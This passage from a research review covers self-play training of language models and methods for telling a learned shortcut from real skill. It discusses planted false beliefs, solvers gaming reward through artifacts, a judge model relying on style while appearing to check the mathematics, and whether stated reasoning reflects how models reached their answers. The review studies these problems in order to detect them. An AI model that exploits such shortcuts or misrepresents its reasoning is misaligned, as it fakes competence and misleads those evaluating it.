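The generator often put the request into the specification instead. Some specifications stated that n does not appear in the list, although the list in the call contained it. Others stated that "the cap value itself does not count", which made the misreading the correct answer. The unplanted model's program implemented these specifications, so the supposedly independent key matched the misreading.

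The experimenters missed this during the runs because they identified the new tasks by checking whether the two keys agreed. The two readings give the same count when the limit is absent from the list, so they took agreement to mean that the limit was absent. But every selected task they could check had the limit in the list. In the second run, the loop trained on more than 50 of these tasks per round. Both runs corrected the original misreading more slowly than the earlier strongly planted ones, but neither tested the remedy, because neither gave the solver the missing cases.

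The planting explains why the generator never left the limit out. The unplanted model, given the same topics for one round, left the limit out in 27% of its checkable tasks. But it rewrote specifications in the same way. Of its 124 tasks that wrongly kept the limit in the list, 31 added a condition that the list violated and 36 redefined the count. A designer who needs a particular kind of input should therefore check the inputs directly.

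### Which problems get in

The choice of which problems to train on can matter more than the reward. Pu and colleagues designed their experiments on predicting program outputs to compare the two. They varied the screen for bad programs, the solver's reward, and the generator's reward. The generator's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, with success measured against either the true output or the output the generator had claimed.

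They ran seven of the eight combinations. With the screen in place, rewarding the solver for agreement among its own answers instead of for the true output lowered accuracy by about four points, while removing the screen lowered it by more than 66 points.

The agreement reward favors bad problems instead of filtering them out. Once the solver has settled on a habitual answer, its answers agree most easily on ambiguous programs, so these earn more reward than clear ones.

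The comparison slightly understates the reward's value, though, because the screen runs every program in the interpreter, so even a solver rewarded only for agreement benefits from the interpreter's check on which problems are sound. A solver can also learn shortcuts despite screening. Chauhan and colleagues kept only programs that ran and printed a single line, and their solver still learned to overcount.

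The screen didn't maintain the supply of useful problems either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's problems entered the training set, and learning stalled. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the limits on difficulty rather than the screen. They also tested a looser screen by applying the strict one for 150 steps and then admitting 5% of the bad programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for the strict run. But another run that admitted 5% from the start ended at about 67%, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

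Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Without the screen, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the generator's reward used the true output than when it used the generator's own claims. They suggest that the generator rewarded using the true output wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could converge more easily.

Another possible explanation is the generator's reward, which Pu and colleagues define to be highest when the solver is always wrong. A generator with access to the true output can therefore find programs that the solver gets wrong, and the solver is then rewarded for agreeing on those wrong answers. With the screen in place, the same two rewards did not cause this damage, and the solver reached 67%.

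The paradox may also be specific to Python. In Pu and colleagues' tiny language, a solver rewarded for agreement and trained without the screen started at about 53% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 38% with the better-informed generator and to 18% with the other.

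## How can a shortcut be told apart from skill?

A solver that uses a shortcut can get the same scores as one with a narrow skill. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the problems, or what the solver sees of them, and check whether the score changes as it would if the solver were using the shortcut. Most such tests can only detect a shortcut that someone already suspects, so a solver that passes them all may still be using one.

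### Guessing without the whole problem

The cheapest test needs no solver at all. Take a sample of generated problems, find the most common answer in one half, and count how often it is right in the other half. The guess can also depend on a feature of the problem, such as its first few words. If a share P(k) of the problems have the value k for this feature, the best guess is right in a share

B = Σₖ P(k) maxₐ P(a | k)

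of cases, where a runs over the possible answers. Suppose 40% of a generator's problems begin "In how many ways", 12 is right for a fifth of these, and no answer is right for more than 5% of the rest. Then B = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, so a solver could get 11% right from the opening words. The problems used to choose the guesses must not also be used to score them. Otherwise, a feature with a different value for every problem would give B = 1.

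A partial-input test replaces the table of frequencies with a trained classifier. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Choose which part of the problem to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test problem.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.
4. Score it on the reduced test problems.

If a classifier given only part of each problem scores clearly above the best constant guess, that part predicts the answer. Testing the same classifier on human-written problems can then check whether the regularity is an artifact of the generator.

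The result of an options-only test depends on whether the model is fine-tuned or only prompted. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after they fine-tuned it on options from other questions. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, had looked less exploitable under prompting, but their fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A team that only prompts a model could therefore conclude that it has removed an artifact when it has not.

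Chandak and colleagues also found signs that model-written options make guessing easier. Their classifier scored 39% on MMLU, which is 19% of the way from random guessing (25%) to a perfect score. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, it got 34% of the way. It scored 61% on a version of MMLU in which a model had written both the questions and the options.

### Does a solver use the clue?

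A partial-input test trains a separate model, so it shows what a solver could exploit rather than what any solver does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to training a person on problems that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the context is removed, but might still learn the task properly if given the whole problem.

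Srikanth and Rudinger tested a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) trained on complete SNLI examples. It scored 91% on them, while a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 70%. They picked examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the labels. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the same hypothesis follows.

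A solver that ignored premises would keep giving the old label and be wrong on most of these examples. The full model averaged 73% on 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% on 300 from a related task, so it was clearly using the premises. But the paper overstates its results when it reports consistent accuracy above 70%, because the model scored only 42% on the 50 examples that changed from neutral to entailment. The model also stayed confident in the old label on a small group of examples, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong artifacts.

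In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about more models and datasets. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a solver that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". They rejected the more obvious test of checking whether the trained solver gives the same answer to an incomplete problem, because the solver has never trained on such input and its answer may be a reaction to the strange format.

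The switching rate depended mostly on the dataset. Fine-tuned models switched at least 97% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, a larger one with strong artifacts. But a strong artifact did not always mean inattention. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, switched at least about 98% of the time, even though part of the input was enough to do much better than guessing. The dispute therefore has no general answer, and experimenters have to test each solver.

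A model's accuracy can rise while its score on the swap test falls. When Elazar and colleagues added more worked examples from MNLI to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy improved but its rate of switching fell from 93% to 62%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized some of the dataset.

A solver can also pass the test with a different shortcut. Randomly paired sentences share few words, so a solver that answers "entailment" only when the words overlap would switch correctly nearly every time. Training on swapped pairs raised one model's switching rate from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to compare the sentences more carefully, or only to recognize unrelated ones. The swap also does not always change the label. In SNLI, where most captions describe a man, a woman or a child doing something, "neutral" was right for only 70% of the swapped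 pairs that Elazar and colleagues checked, so they left that dataset out.

### When a partial-input test finds nothing

A classifier that fails on part of the input does not show that the data are clean either, because an artifact may depend on a combination of parts. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of words gives away the label:

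| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither word alone helps predict the label. A hypothesis-only classifier and a premise-only classifier would both fail to detect the code, but a solver given both sentences could learn it and ignore the rest of the text.

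Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. With the extra word, it solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For example, "camera" helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. They call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people facing a camera are usually smiling, but the general point doesn't depend on this example.

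In generated math problems, the equivalent might be a number that reveals the answer only for one template. Separate frequency tables for the numbers and the templates might not show this link.

### When the guess takes skill

Current reasoning models complicate the test in a further way, because they can work out a good deal from part of a problem. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always chose the most frequent option letter. Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

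- **Memory.** They showed the question with all four options blank or identical, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models barely beat the baseline in one case, which argues against exact memorization but not against looser kinds.
- **Single options.** They showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On two of the benchmarks, this explained only part of the score, so the models were also comparing options. (A rule like "pick the longest option" needs such a comparison, so showing options one at a time would miss it.)
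- **The missing question.** They had the models guess the question from the options and then answer it. Among 43 cases in which Llama 2 reached the right answer through an answerable question, its question matched the real one 42% of the time.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly from the options alone. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. If the newer models mainly used reasoning to look for clues in the options, one would expect reasoning to help more without the question.

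For that reason, the *BenchMarker* toolkit by Balepur and colleagues asks three models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if they choose correctly but their guessed question doesn't match the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched and agreed with human labels on 82% of a sample of 271. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%, so the judge is useful but makes many mistakes.

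This distinction is sensible for judging a benchmark, but less helpful for training. A solver that reconstructs the question from the options uses real knowledge, but its method works only when there are options. Another test is to remove the options and have the solver write its own answer. When Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats on hard competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B often picked the correct option for problems it could not solve without options. Free answers are harder for any solver, so the useful comparison is how much training improves scores in each format.

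### Changing who wrote the problem

A more direct test uses two versions of the same problems, one written by the generator and one by people, with the same underlying task and answer key. The experimenter scores the solver on both versions before and after training. If the solver improves more on the generator's versions, something about how the generator writes is helping.

BugSourceBench, the benchmark by Choi and colleagues, works this way. Scores may still differ between its sources because one author's bugs are harder to repair, so the gain is more informative than the final score. But even the gain cannot distinguish a shortcut from a narrow skill.

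In mathematics, the problem and its wording are hard to separate. An experimenter could give the generator and a group of people the same equations and have both write word problems based on them. Any differences between the two sets would then be in the stories and phrasing, but the test would not detect bias in the generator's usual choice of equations.

One test compares solvers trained on different generators and needs no human-written problems. The experimenter trains a separate copy of the solver on a fixed set of problems from each generator, then tests every copy on every generator's problems. Each copy should start from the same model and get the same amount of training. If a copy does much better on its own generator's problems than the other copies do, it has learned something specific to that generator.

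Good scores elsewhere in the matrix are harder to interpret because generators share habits. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, even classifiers restricted to the 50 most informative words in one model's hypotheses beat guessing on the other models' hypotheses. A second matrix built with partial-input classifiers is a sensible control. If these classifiers also beat guessing on other generators' problems, a shared artifact could explain the solvers' gains. Otherwise, the gains are better evidence of skill, though this control too would miss an artifact that spans several parts of the problem.

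In self-play, saved checkpoints can serve as different generators. Choi and colleagues tested one fixed solver on bugs from successive versions of the generator and found that the bugs were getting harder for that solver. They also tested successive versions of the solver on bugs from one fixed generator and found that the solver was getting better at repairing them. Neither test shows whether people would encounter such bugs in practice.

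### Changing the problem

The experimenter has to edit individual problems to find out which clue a solver uses. In a contrast set, each test item comes with a slightly edited version that has a different right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger, for example, rewrote premises in this way. One of them made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the old or intended label, which guards against edits that do not change the answer.

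Neighbour items, on which a suspected shortcut and the true rule give different answers, also help distinguish a shortcut from skill. To test for the longest-option rule, an experimenter could add words to a wrong option until it is the longest, without making it true. In the invented example, the solver that picks the longest option when it cannot answer scored 80%. If the longest option were always wrong, that solver would be right only on the third of questions it can answer. A solver with a narrow skill would still score 80%.

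Neighbour items should include cases that the solver got right before training. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, only those cases revealed the overcounting rule. The study also kept separate counts of true answers, answers that followed the planted misreading, and all other answers. In one control run, answers that followed the misreading fell from 75% to 61%, but other errors replaced them and true answers did not increase, so the fall alone could have been mistaken for progress.

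The main limitation of neighbour items is that someone has to think of the wrong rule before testing for it. The possible rules are unlimited, so a solver that passes a hundred neighbour items designed around option length may still rely on the position of a number. Edits can also introduce new artifacts, for instance if every lengthened option contains the same kind of filler.

Rewording the problems requires less guesswork about which clue the solver may be using. A person or another model rewords each generated problem without changing the quantities, solution or answer. Someone then checks that the answer key still holds, and the untrained and trained solvers answer both versions. If training improves results much less on the reworded problems, the trained solver probably depended on the original wording.

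Rewording can make a problem harder or easier by itself, and Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple paraphrases fooled language models that had nothing to do with self-play. The experimenter therefore needs a control in which the same writer rewords human-written problems. Let g be the gain on generated problems, g′ the gain on their reworded versions, and h and h′ the same for human-written problems. The relevant quantity is

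(g − g′) − (h − h′).

If the gain falls by 10 points on generated problems and by 2 on human-written ones, about 8 points depended on the generator's wording. The other 2 points may reflect general brittleness.

Researchers can also make the opposite edit and rewrite human-written problems in the generator's style. If style caused a loss on human-written problems, as Kuba and colleagues suspected in their chatbot experiment, this edit should reduce the loss.

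Rewording a problem keeps its numbers and its method of solution, so a solver can still exploit any artifact in them. The new writer may also fix a flawed problem without being asked, and any change in the score would then come from the fix rather than the style. A solver with a narrow skill passes the test, as it should, because it can actually solve these problems.

Balepur and colleagues made such a change to remove one specific clue. The question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct, the model chose the bottle instead. This example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often solvers rely on such clues,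 since it covers only one question and a model that could not see the whole problem.

### Reading the solver's reasoning

A solver sometimes states its shortcut in its solution. The experimenter can sample solutions from before and after training and count the arguments that rely on how such problems are usually written, such as "the answer is probably a whole number" or "the last condition must be the important one". Two people should label the samples without knowing which version of the solver wrote them.

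Balepur and colleagues did this with 180 solutions by models that had seen only the options. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other solutions, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Shallow arguments were more common in wrong answers than in right ones on the school science questions, but there was no clear difference on a second benchmark.

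A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the models mentioned or reacted to clues planted in 42 questions. However, the planted clues were blatant, such as a duplicated option or the word "banana" among scientific purposes. A model that mentions such clues may not mention that one option is slightly longer than the others, and may not even represent this in a form it could report. The prompt had also told the models to use any strategy necessary, so disclosing a guess did not conflict with their instructions.

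A solver's explicit argument from the problem author's habits is good evidence of a shortcut if the solver's answer changes when the experimenter removes the clue. The absence of such arguments is only weak evidence against a shortcut, since Li and colleagues' judge relied on style while appearing to check the mathematics. Shallow remarks can also be harmless. The models in the 2025 study usually made them only after solving the problem when they saw complete questions.

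### Tracking both scores during training

A solver can improve on human-written problems early in training and lose that improvement later, as in the code-repair experiment, so a single measurement at the end may miss the most important change. Researchers can detect this change by saving the solver at regular intervals and scoring each version on held-out human-written problems and on the generator's problems.

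The reward in the training log is a poor measure of the second score when the generator adapts. A generator rewarded for problems of medium difficulty keeps the solver's success rate near one half however much the solver learns. The experimenter should therefore hold out some generated problems from the start of training and test the solver on them throughout. Adding a fresh sample at each interval shows what has changed in the generator.

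Choi and colleagues used 81 tasks to choose which version of their solver to keep and 127 others for the final results. The separation matters because the version that scores highest on one set of problems usually does so partly by luck.

A growing gap between the two scores can show when something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Wrong answer keys, drift, narrow skill and shortcuts can all produce it. The gap can also grow without any harm, if the solver is improving on both kinds of problem but faster on the generated ones.

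### An example with 500 problems

Suppose a team trains a solver on problems from its own generator and tests it on three sets of 500 problems: new ones from the same generator, ones from a second generator, and ones written by humans. In this invented example, the solver scores 50% on each set before training.

| Test set | Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
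| Own generator | 105 | 30 | 15 | 10.6 to 19.4 |
| Second generator | 90 | 45 | 9 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Human-written | 70 | 65 | 1 | −3.6 to 5.6 |

The same problems test the solver before and after training, so only those on which its answer changed matter. If b become right and c become wrong out of n, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For the first row this is √(135 − 75²/500)/500, or about 2.2 points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the interval.

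The solver clearly improved on its own generator, but the gain could come from skill, a shortcut or both. It also clearly improved on the second generator, so at least part of what it learned is not unique to the first. This favours skill only if the two generators don't share the artifact that a shortcut would exploit.

The 1-point gain on human-written problems is compatible with no gain, but also with a useful gain of 5 points. The team would need about 10,000 problems to narrow the interval to one point on either side, assuming the solver's answers changed as often as they did in this test.

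Comparing the gains with each other gives firmer conclusions. The solver gained 14 points more on its own generator's problems than on human-written ones (interval 7.7 to 20.3), so much of the improvement did not carry over. It also gained 8 points more on the second generator's problems than on the human-written ones (1.6 to 14.4). But the interval for the 6-point difference between the two generators includes zero (−0.3 to 12.3), so the team can't be sure that the solver learned anything specific to its own generator.

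These intervals account only for variation in the choice of problems, and another training run might produce a different solver. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, two runs that started from the same planted model and used the same kind of answer key had truth-rate intervals of 0.20 to 0.36 and 0.50 to 0.67. Because results can differ this much between runs, the team should repeat the training before it trusts a difference of a few points.

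None of the three comparisons separates a shortcut from a narrow skill. For that, the team needs two more sets of problems:

| New test set | If the solver learned a shortcut | If it learned a narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| Own generator's problems with the suspected artifact removed | The gain mostly disappears | The gain stays near 15 points |
| Human-written problems of the kind the generator writes | Little or no gain | A large gain |

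The first set comes from rewording the 500 problems or making the answer options equally long. If the gain drops from 15 points to 3, the solver was using whatever the edit removed. If the gain is still 14, the solver may have a narrow skill or be using an artifact that the edit left.

The second set helps decide between these. A solver that has learned a type of problem should also do better on problems of that type written by people. The team's 500 human-written problems are too few for this test. If one in fifteen is of the right type, the team has about 33, and the interval would extend roughly 18 points on either side. The team has to collect several hundred more of that type, and the people who choose them should look at the method of solution rather than at wording that resembles the generator's.

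### Where to start with limited means

A small team should start with tests that need few resources or would be hard to run later, and leave tests that need extra training runs until last.

1. **Before training, look for artifacts in the generated problems.** Answer frequencies take minutes, and a fine-tuned partial-input classifier costs far less than reinforcement learning. If either finds an artifact, the team can fix the problems before a solver learns to exploit it.
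2. **Set aside human-written problems and a fixed sample of generated ones, and score saved versions of the solver on both.** This adds only the cost of answering the problems. The team has to plan it in advance, because it can't recover a version that it did not save.
3. **If the gap grows, check 100 or 200 recent problems and their answer keys by hand.** Invalid problems and wrong keys can cause the same gap, and the later tests are hard to interpret if many of the keys are wrong.
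4. **Read a sample of solutions, then edit the problems.** The solutions may suggest which clue to remove. Rewording and neighbour items need no further training, and they are the first tests on this list that can distinguish a shortcut from a narrow skill.
5. **Collect human-written problems of the generator's favourite kinds.** This takes people's time, so it makes sense only if the gain has survived the edits and the team wants to know whether the remaining skill is real.
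6. **Repeat the training, and build a matrix of generators only if money remains.** A second run of the same setup comes first, because it shows how much results vary by chance. With three generators, the matrix needs at least three training runs, and shared habits could still leave its result ambiguous.

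## Why do gains on model-written problems carry over poorly to human-written ones, and when do they carry over?

Even when the answer keys are correct, a solver can improve on its generator's problems without improving on human-written ones. It may have learned a shortcut, acquired a narrow skill, or lost an ability it had before training. More than one of these can happen at once, and an average score can hide them all.

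### Shortcuts, narrow skill and displacement

A shortcut stops helping when human-written problems lack the artifact it relies on, and it lowers the score when the artifact is more common in wrong answers. The invented solver can answer a third of the multiple-choice questions and picks the longest option on the rest. If the longest option is right a quarter of the time in human-written questions, the solver scores ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = 50%, the same as if it guessed on the rest. If human authors often pad a wrong option, so that the longest is right only 10% of the time, the score falls to 40%. BERT's drop in accuracy when it moved between SWAG and HellaSwag is consistent with this explanation, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

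A solver with a narrow skill gets better at human-written problems of the kind it practised and stays the same on all others.

Training can also displace ability. A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that helps with generated problems can make it worse at something else. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, report a loss that no artifact can explain. They rewarded a small reasoning model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, merely for putting its answers between the right tags. Its score on one question-answering benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.48, while its scores on two others hardly changed. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was right, so the model had no artifact to exploit. (It may still have been able to answer the questions and only changed how it responded.)

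Gains on one type of question and losses on others can cancel out, so that training seems to have done almost nothing. The hypothetical solver that mastered one type of question gained 3.3 points on average on human-written problems. If it had also lost 4 points on every other type, its average would instead have fallen by 0.4 points.

The causes make different predictions about parts of the test:

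| What to look at | Shortcut | Narrow skill | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written problems like the generated ones | Little gain, or a loss | Large gain | No clear prediction |
| Human-written problems of other kinds | Change only where the solver finds its cue | No change | Loss |
| Answers that were right before training and are wrong after it | Mostly agree with the shortcut | Only as many as chance produces | Follow no single rule |

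The newly wrong answers are probably the most informative. If most of them pick the longest option, the solver has learned a shortcut. If the mistakes vary and occur on problems unlike the generated ones, displacement is more likely. None of the studies below ran this full comparison, so the causes of their results are mostly inferred.

### Random errors and real ones

The mismatch between artificial and human problems predates self-play with language models. Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, trained a model to repair Python code that does not parse. A common approach at the time was to damage working code at random and train a "fixer" to undo the damage. Yasunaga and Liang did this with 2.6 million working snippets, damaging each one eight times by dropping, inserting or replacing one to three tokens. They then tested the fixer on about 15,000 broken snippets from public code.

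The fixer repaired 62.0% of them, and further training on random damage only raised this to about 63%. A repair counted if the new code parsed and differed from the broken code by fewer than five tokens, whether or not the code did what its author wanted.

The failures follow the training data closely. The middle column below gives the original fixer's success rate on some of the real errors:

| Error in real code | Trained on random damage | Retrained on realistic errors |
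|---|---|---|
| Missing colon | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Unclosed parenthesis, not nested | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| Unclosed parenthesis, nested | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Unexpected indent | 24.6% | 88.4% |
| Redundant pair of parentheses | 13.8% | 89.4% |

Random damage often removes a colon, so the fixer trained on many examples of putting one back. Random damage almost never creates a redundant pair of parentheses, because it would have to insert both in the right places, so the fixer saw few examples of removing them. The fixer's skill was narrow, and these results can be explained without assuming that it used a shortcut.

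Yasunaga and Liang then ran the fixer on another 23,000 real broken snippets and kept the repairs that parsed. They reversed these pairs of broken and repaired code to train a "breaker", which learned to damage working code in the ways that people do. They then retrained the fixer on both the real errors and the breaker's. After two rounds, it repaired 90.5% of the test snippets.

In a variant, the fixer was trained only on the breaker's errors and still reached 84.6%. Gains from training on artificial errors can therefore carry over well to real ones when the model that writes the errors has learned from real ones. But this was supervised training on a simple task, and the errors that carried over poorly came from random edits, not from a language model's habits.

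### Accidental and deliberate bugs

Language models can plant more complicated bugs than random edits can, but a deliberate bug may still differ from an honest mistake. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared the two. They had Claude Sonnet 4 work as a software agent in 128 Python repositories, with one of two instructions:

- **Deliberate bugs:** introduce a subtle bug that makes an existing test fail and takes a debugger to find.
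- **Accidental bugs:** think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test then fails, the code becomes a training problem.

(According to the paper's overview, if no test failed, the researchers had the agent keep changing the code until one did. Some of the accidents were therefore not entirely accidental.)

A language model wrote a bug report from the output of the failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4 then tried to repair the bugs, and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, trained to imitate its successful attempts. The main comparison therefore uses imitation, not reinforcement learning. The smaller model first trained on 5,621 repairs of bugs from two existing collections, and then on about 1,200 more from a single source. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub. The scores are averages of three runs:

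| Source of the extra repairs | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No extra repairs | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith (existing artificial bugs) | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym (reversed human edits) | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

Sonwane and colleagues report that training on accidental bugs gave 2% better results with half the data, but their paper describes the comparison inconsistently. The abstract compares 1,200 bugs with 3,000, the introduction compares 1,200 repair attempts with 2,300, and the method section describes sets of equal size. The table supports a two-point advantage at equal size, but not the claim about half the data.

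Two points is about ten issues out of 500. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adding the accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on accidental bugs did slightly better, scoring 52.4% with the larger model and 42.2% with the smaller one, but there was no matching run on deliberate bugs.

The two kinds of bug also differ in difficulty and size. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 55% of the deliberate bugs but only 41% of the accidental ones, so the accidental bugs may have been better practice because they were harder. The average change that introduced an accidental bug was 4,376 tokens long and touched 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens and 1.3 files for a deliberate bug. The figures for SWE-bench Verified are 394 tokens and 1.2 files, so the deliberate bugs are much closer in size to the human ones.

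When a language model sorted the bugs into ten types, the accidental bugs had a mix of types similar to that of the human-written sets, while most deliberate bugs involved stale state or data wrongly shared between two parts of a program. But the instructions for deliberate bugs had suggested these types, so the difference may come from the prompt rather than from the intention to create a bug.

Some of the accidental bugs are also odd. In one, the agent added a new category to a library that generates fake data, and an old test failed because it checked for the original list. In another, the failing test prints "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and a request to update the test's stored values. A programmer would probably update the test in both cases, but the solver has to undo the improvement.

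*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) also produces bugs without asking a model for them. It deletes the body of a function, has a language model rewrite it without seeing the original, and keeps the versions that fail a test. An agent trained on the resulting bugs solved 15.3% of the issues in SWE-Bench Lite, compared with 13% for training on manually curated data. This is further evidence that model-written bugs can be about as useful as human ones, but the paper doesn't compare them with bugs that a model was asked to write.

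### Learning from people who do not exist

Kabra and colleagues found that training on problems about invented people, written from a rigid template, can help solvers answer real questions, which suggests that realism isn't essential. They studied multi-hop questions, which require the solver to combine facts from several places. One of their training sets, PhantomWiki, contains random worlds of 25 fictional people, each with a short encyclopedia-style article. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching.

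In one training set, a program generates the people, questions and answers, so the answer key is correct by construction. The other training sets contain arithmetic word problems, family trees, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The researchers trained small models with GRPO on 10,000 problems from one set at a time, then tested them on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks that draw mainly on Wikipedia. Each test prompt contained every passage needed to answer the question.

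They measured performance with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference. Training on PhantomWiki raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by between 56% and 131% of its starting value, depending on the benchmark. Arithmetic helped too. These are the scores on HotpotQA, one of the Wikipedia benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Reward for answer tags only | Imitating arithmetic solutions | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic |
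|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Kabra and colleagues attribute the gains to "knowledge composition", meaning that the models learned to find one piece of information and use it to look for the next, whatever the subject. The invented facts cannot have helped with questions about Wikipedia, and the models also improved on new fictional worlds and on questions with more steps than any in training.

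The most direct evidence comes from two benchmarks that list the correct intermediate answers. As training went on, these answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Better answer formatting alone would not explain this increase.

The account is less certain for Qwen3-1.7B than for Qwen3-0.6B. The paper attributes all of the Qwen3 models' gains to knowledge composition because rewarding answer tags did not help them. But that reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's HotpotQA score by 0.05, compared with 0.07 for reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's gain came from knowledge composition. Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.02 from the tag reward and 0.12 from arithmetic, which fits the account much better.

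The paper also concludes that gains from imitation do not carry over, although imitation raised the smaller model's score from 0.36 to 0.40. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over better for both models, and training directly on real questions worked better still.

These problems are extremely repetitive, yet the models still improved. A likely reason is that the regularities in the templates do not predict the answers. When a program draws names and relationships at random, the wording gives a solver little information about the answer, whereas a language model may choose the wording and the answer together. Someone could test this conjecture by linking a phrase in the templates to certain answers and checking whether the gains on real questions disappear.

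### Self-play in real repositories

The strongest result for self-play comes from software. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used one model with 32 billion parameters both to plant bugs in real repositories and to repair them:

1. The generator explores a repository and works out how to run its tests.
2. It breaks the code so that some tests fail, then deletes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
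3. A program checks that the bug is real and that every changed file contributes to it.
4. The solver sees the broken code and the tests that the generator removed, but no description of the bug in ordinary language.
5. The solver earns a reward only if all the tests pass after its repair.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so the gain there is too large to be noise. Self-play also stayed ahead of a baseline that trained in the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

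The solver had never practised on issues written in ordinary language, so the gain is unlikely to come from exploiting a shortcut in the generator's wording. But in both training and the benchmark, the solver explores a repository with the same tools and edits it until the tests pass, so even a narrow skill could cover most of what the benchmark requires.

SWE-bench Verified is now in doubt. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organization, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Bad tests should affect a model's score in much the same way before and after training, but if the model has seen the answers, training may only make it recall them more often.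 The gain on SWE-Bench Pro does not depend on these problems, but the two-point advantage of accidental bugs is in doubt because it was measured on no other benchmark.

The type of bug mattered here too. When the prompt just asked for bugs, the generator tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver improved least. Removing large pieces of code worked better. The best method combined such removals with undoing changes from the repository's history, some of which had fixed real bugs. As in the comparison of accidental and deliberate bugs, the more useful problems were also larger, so their size may explain the gains rather than their realism.

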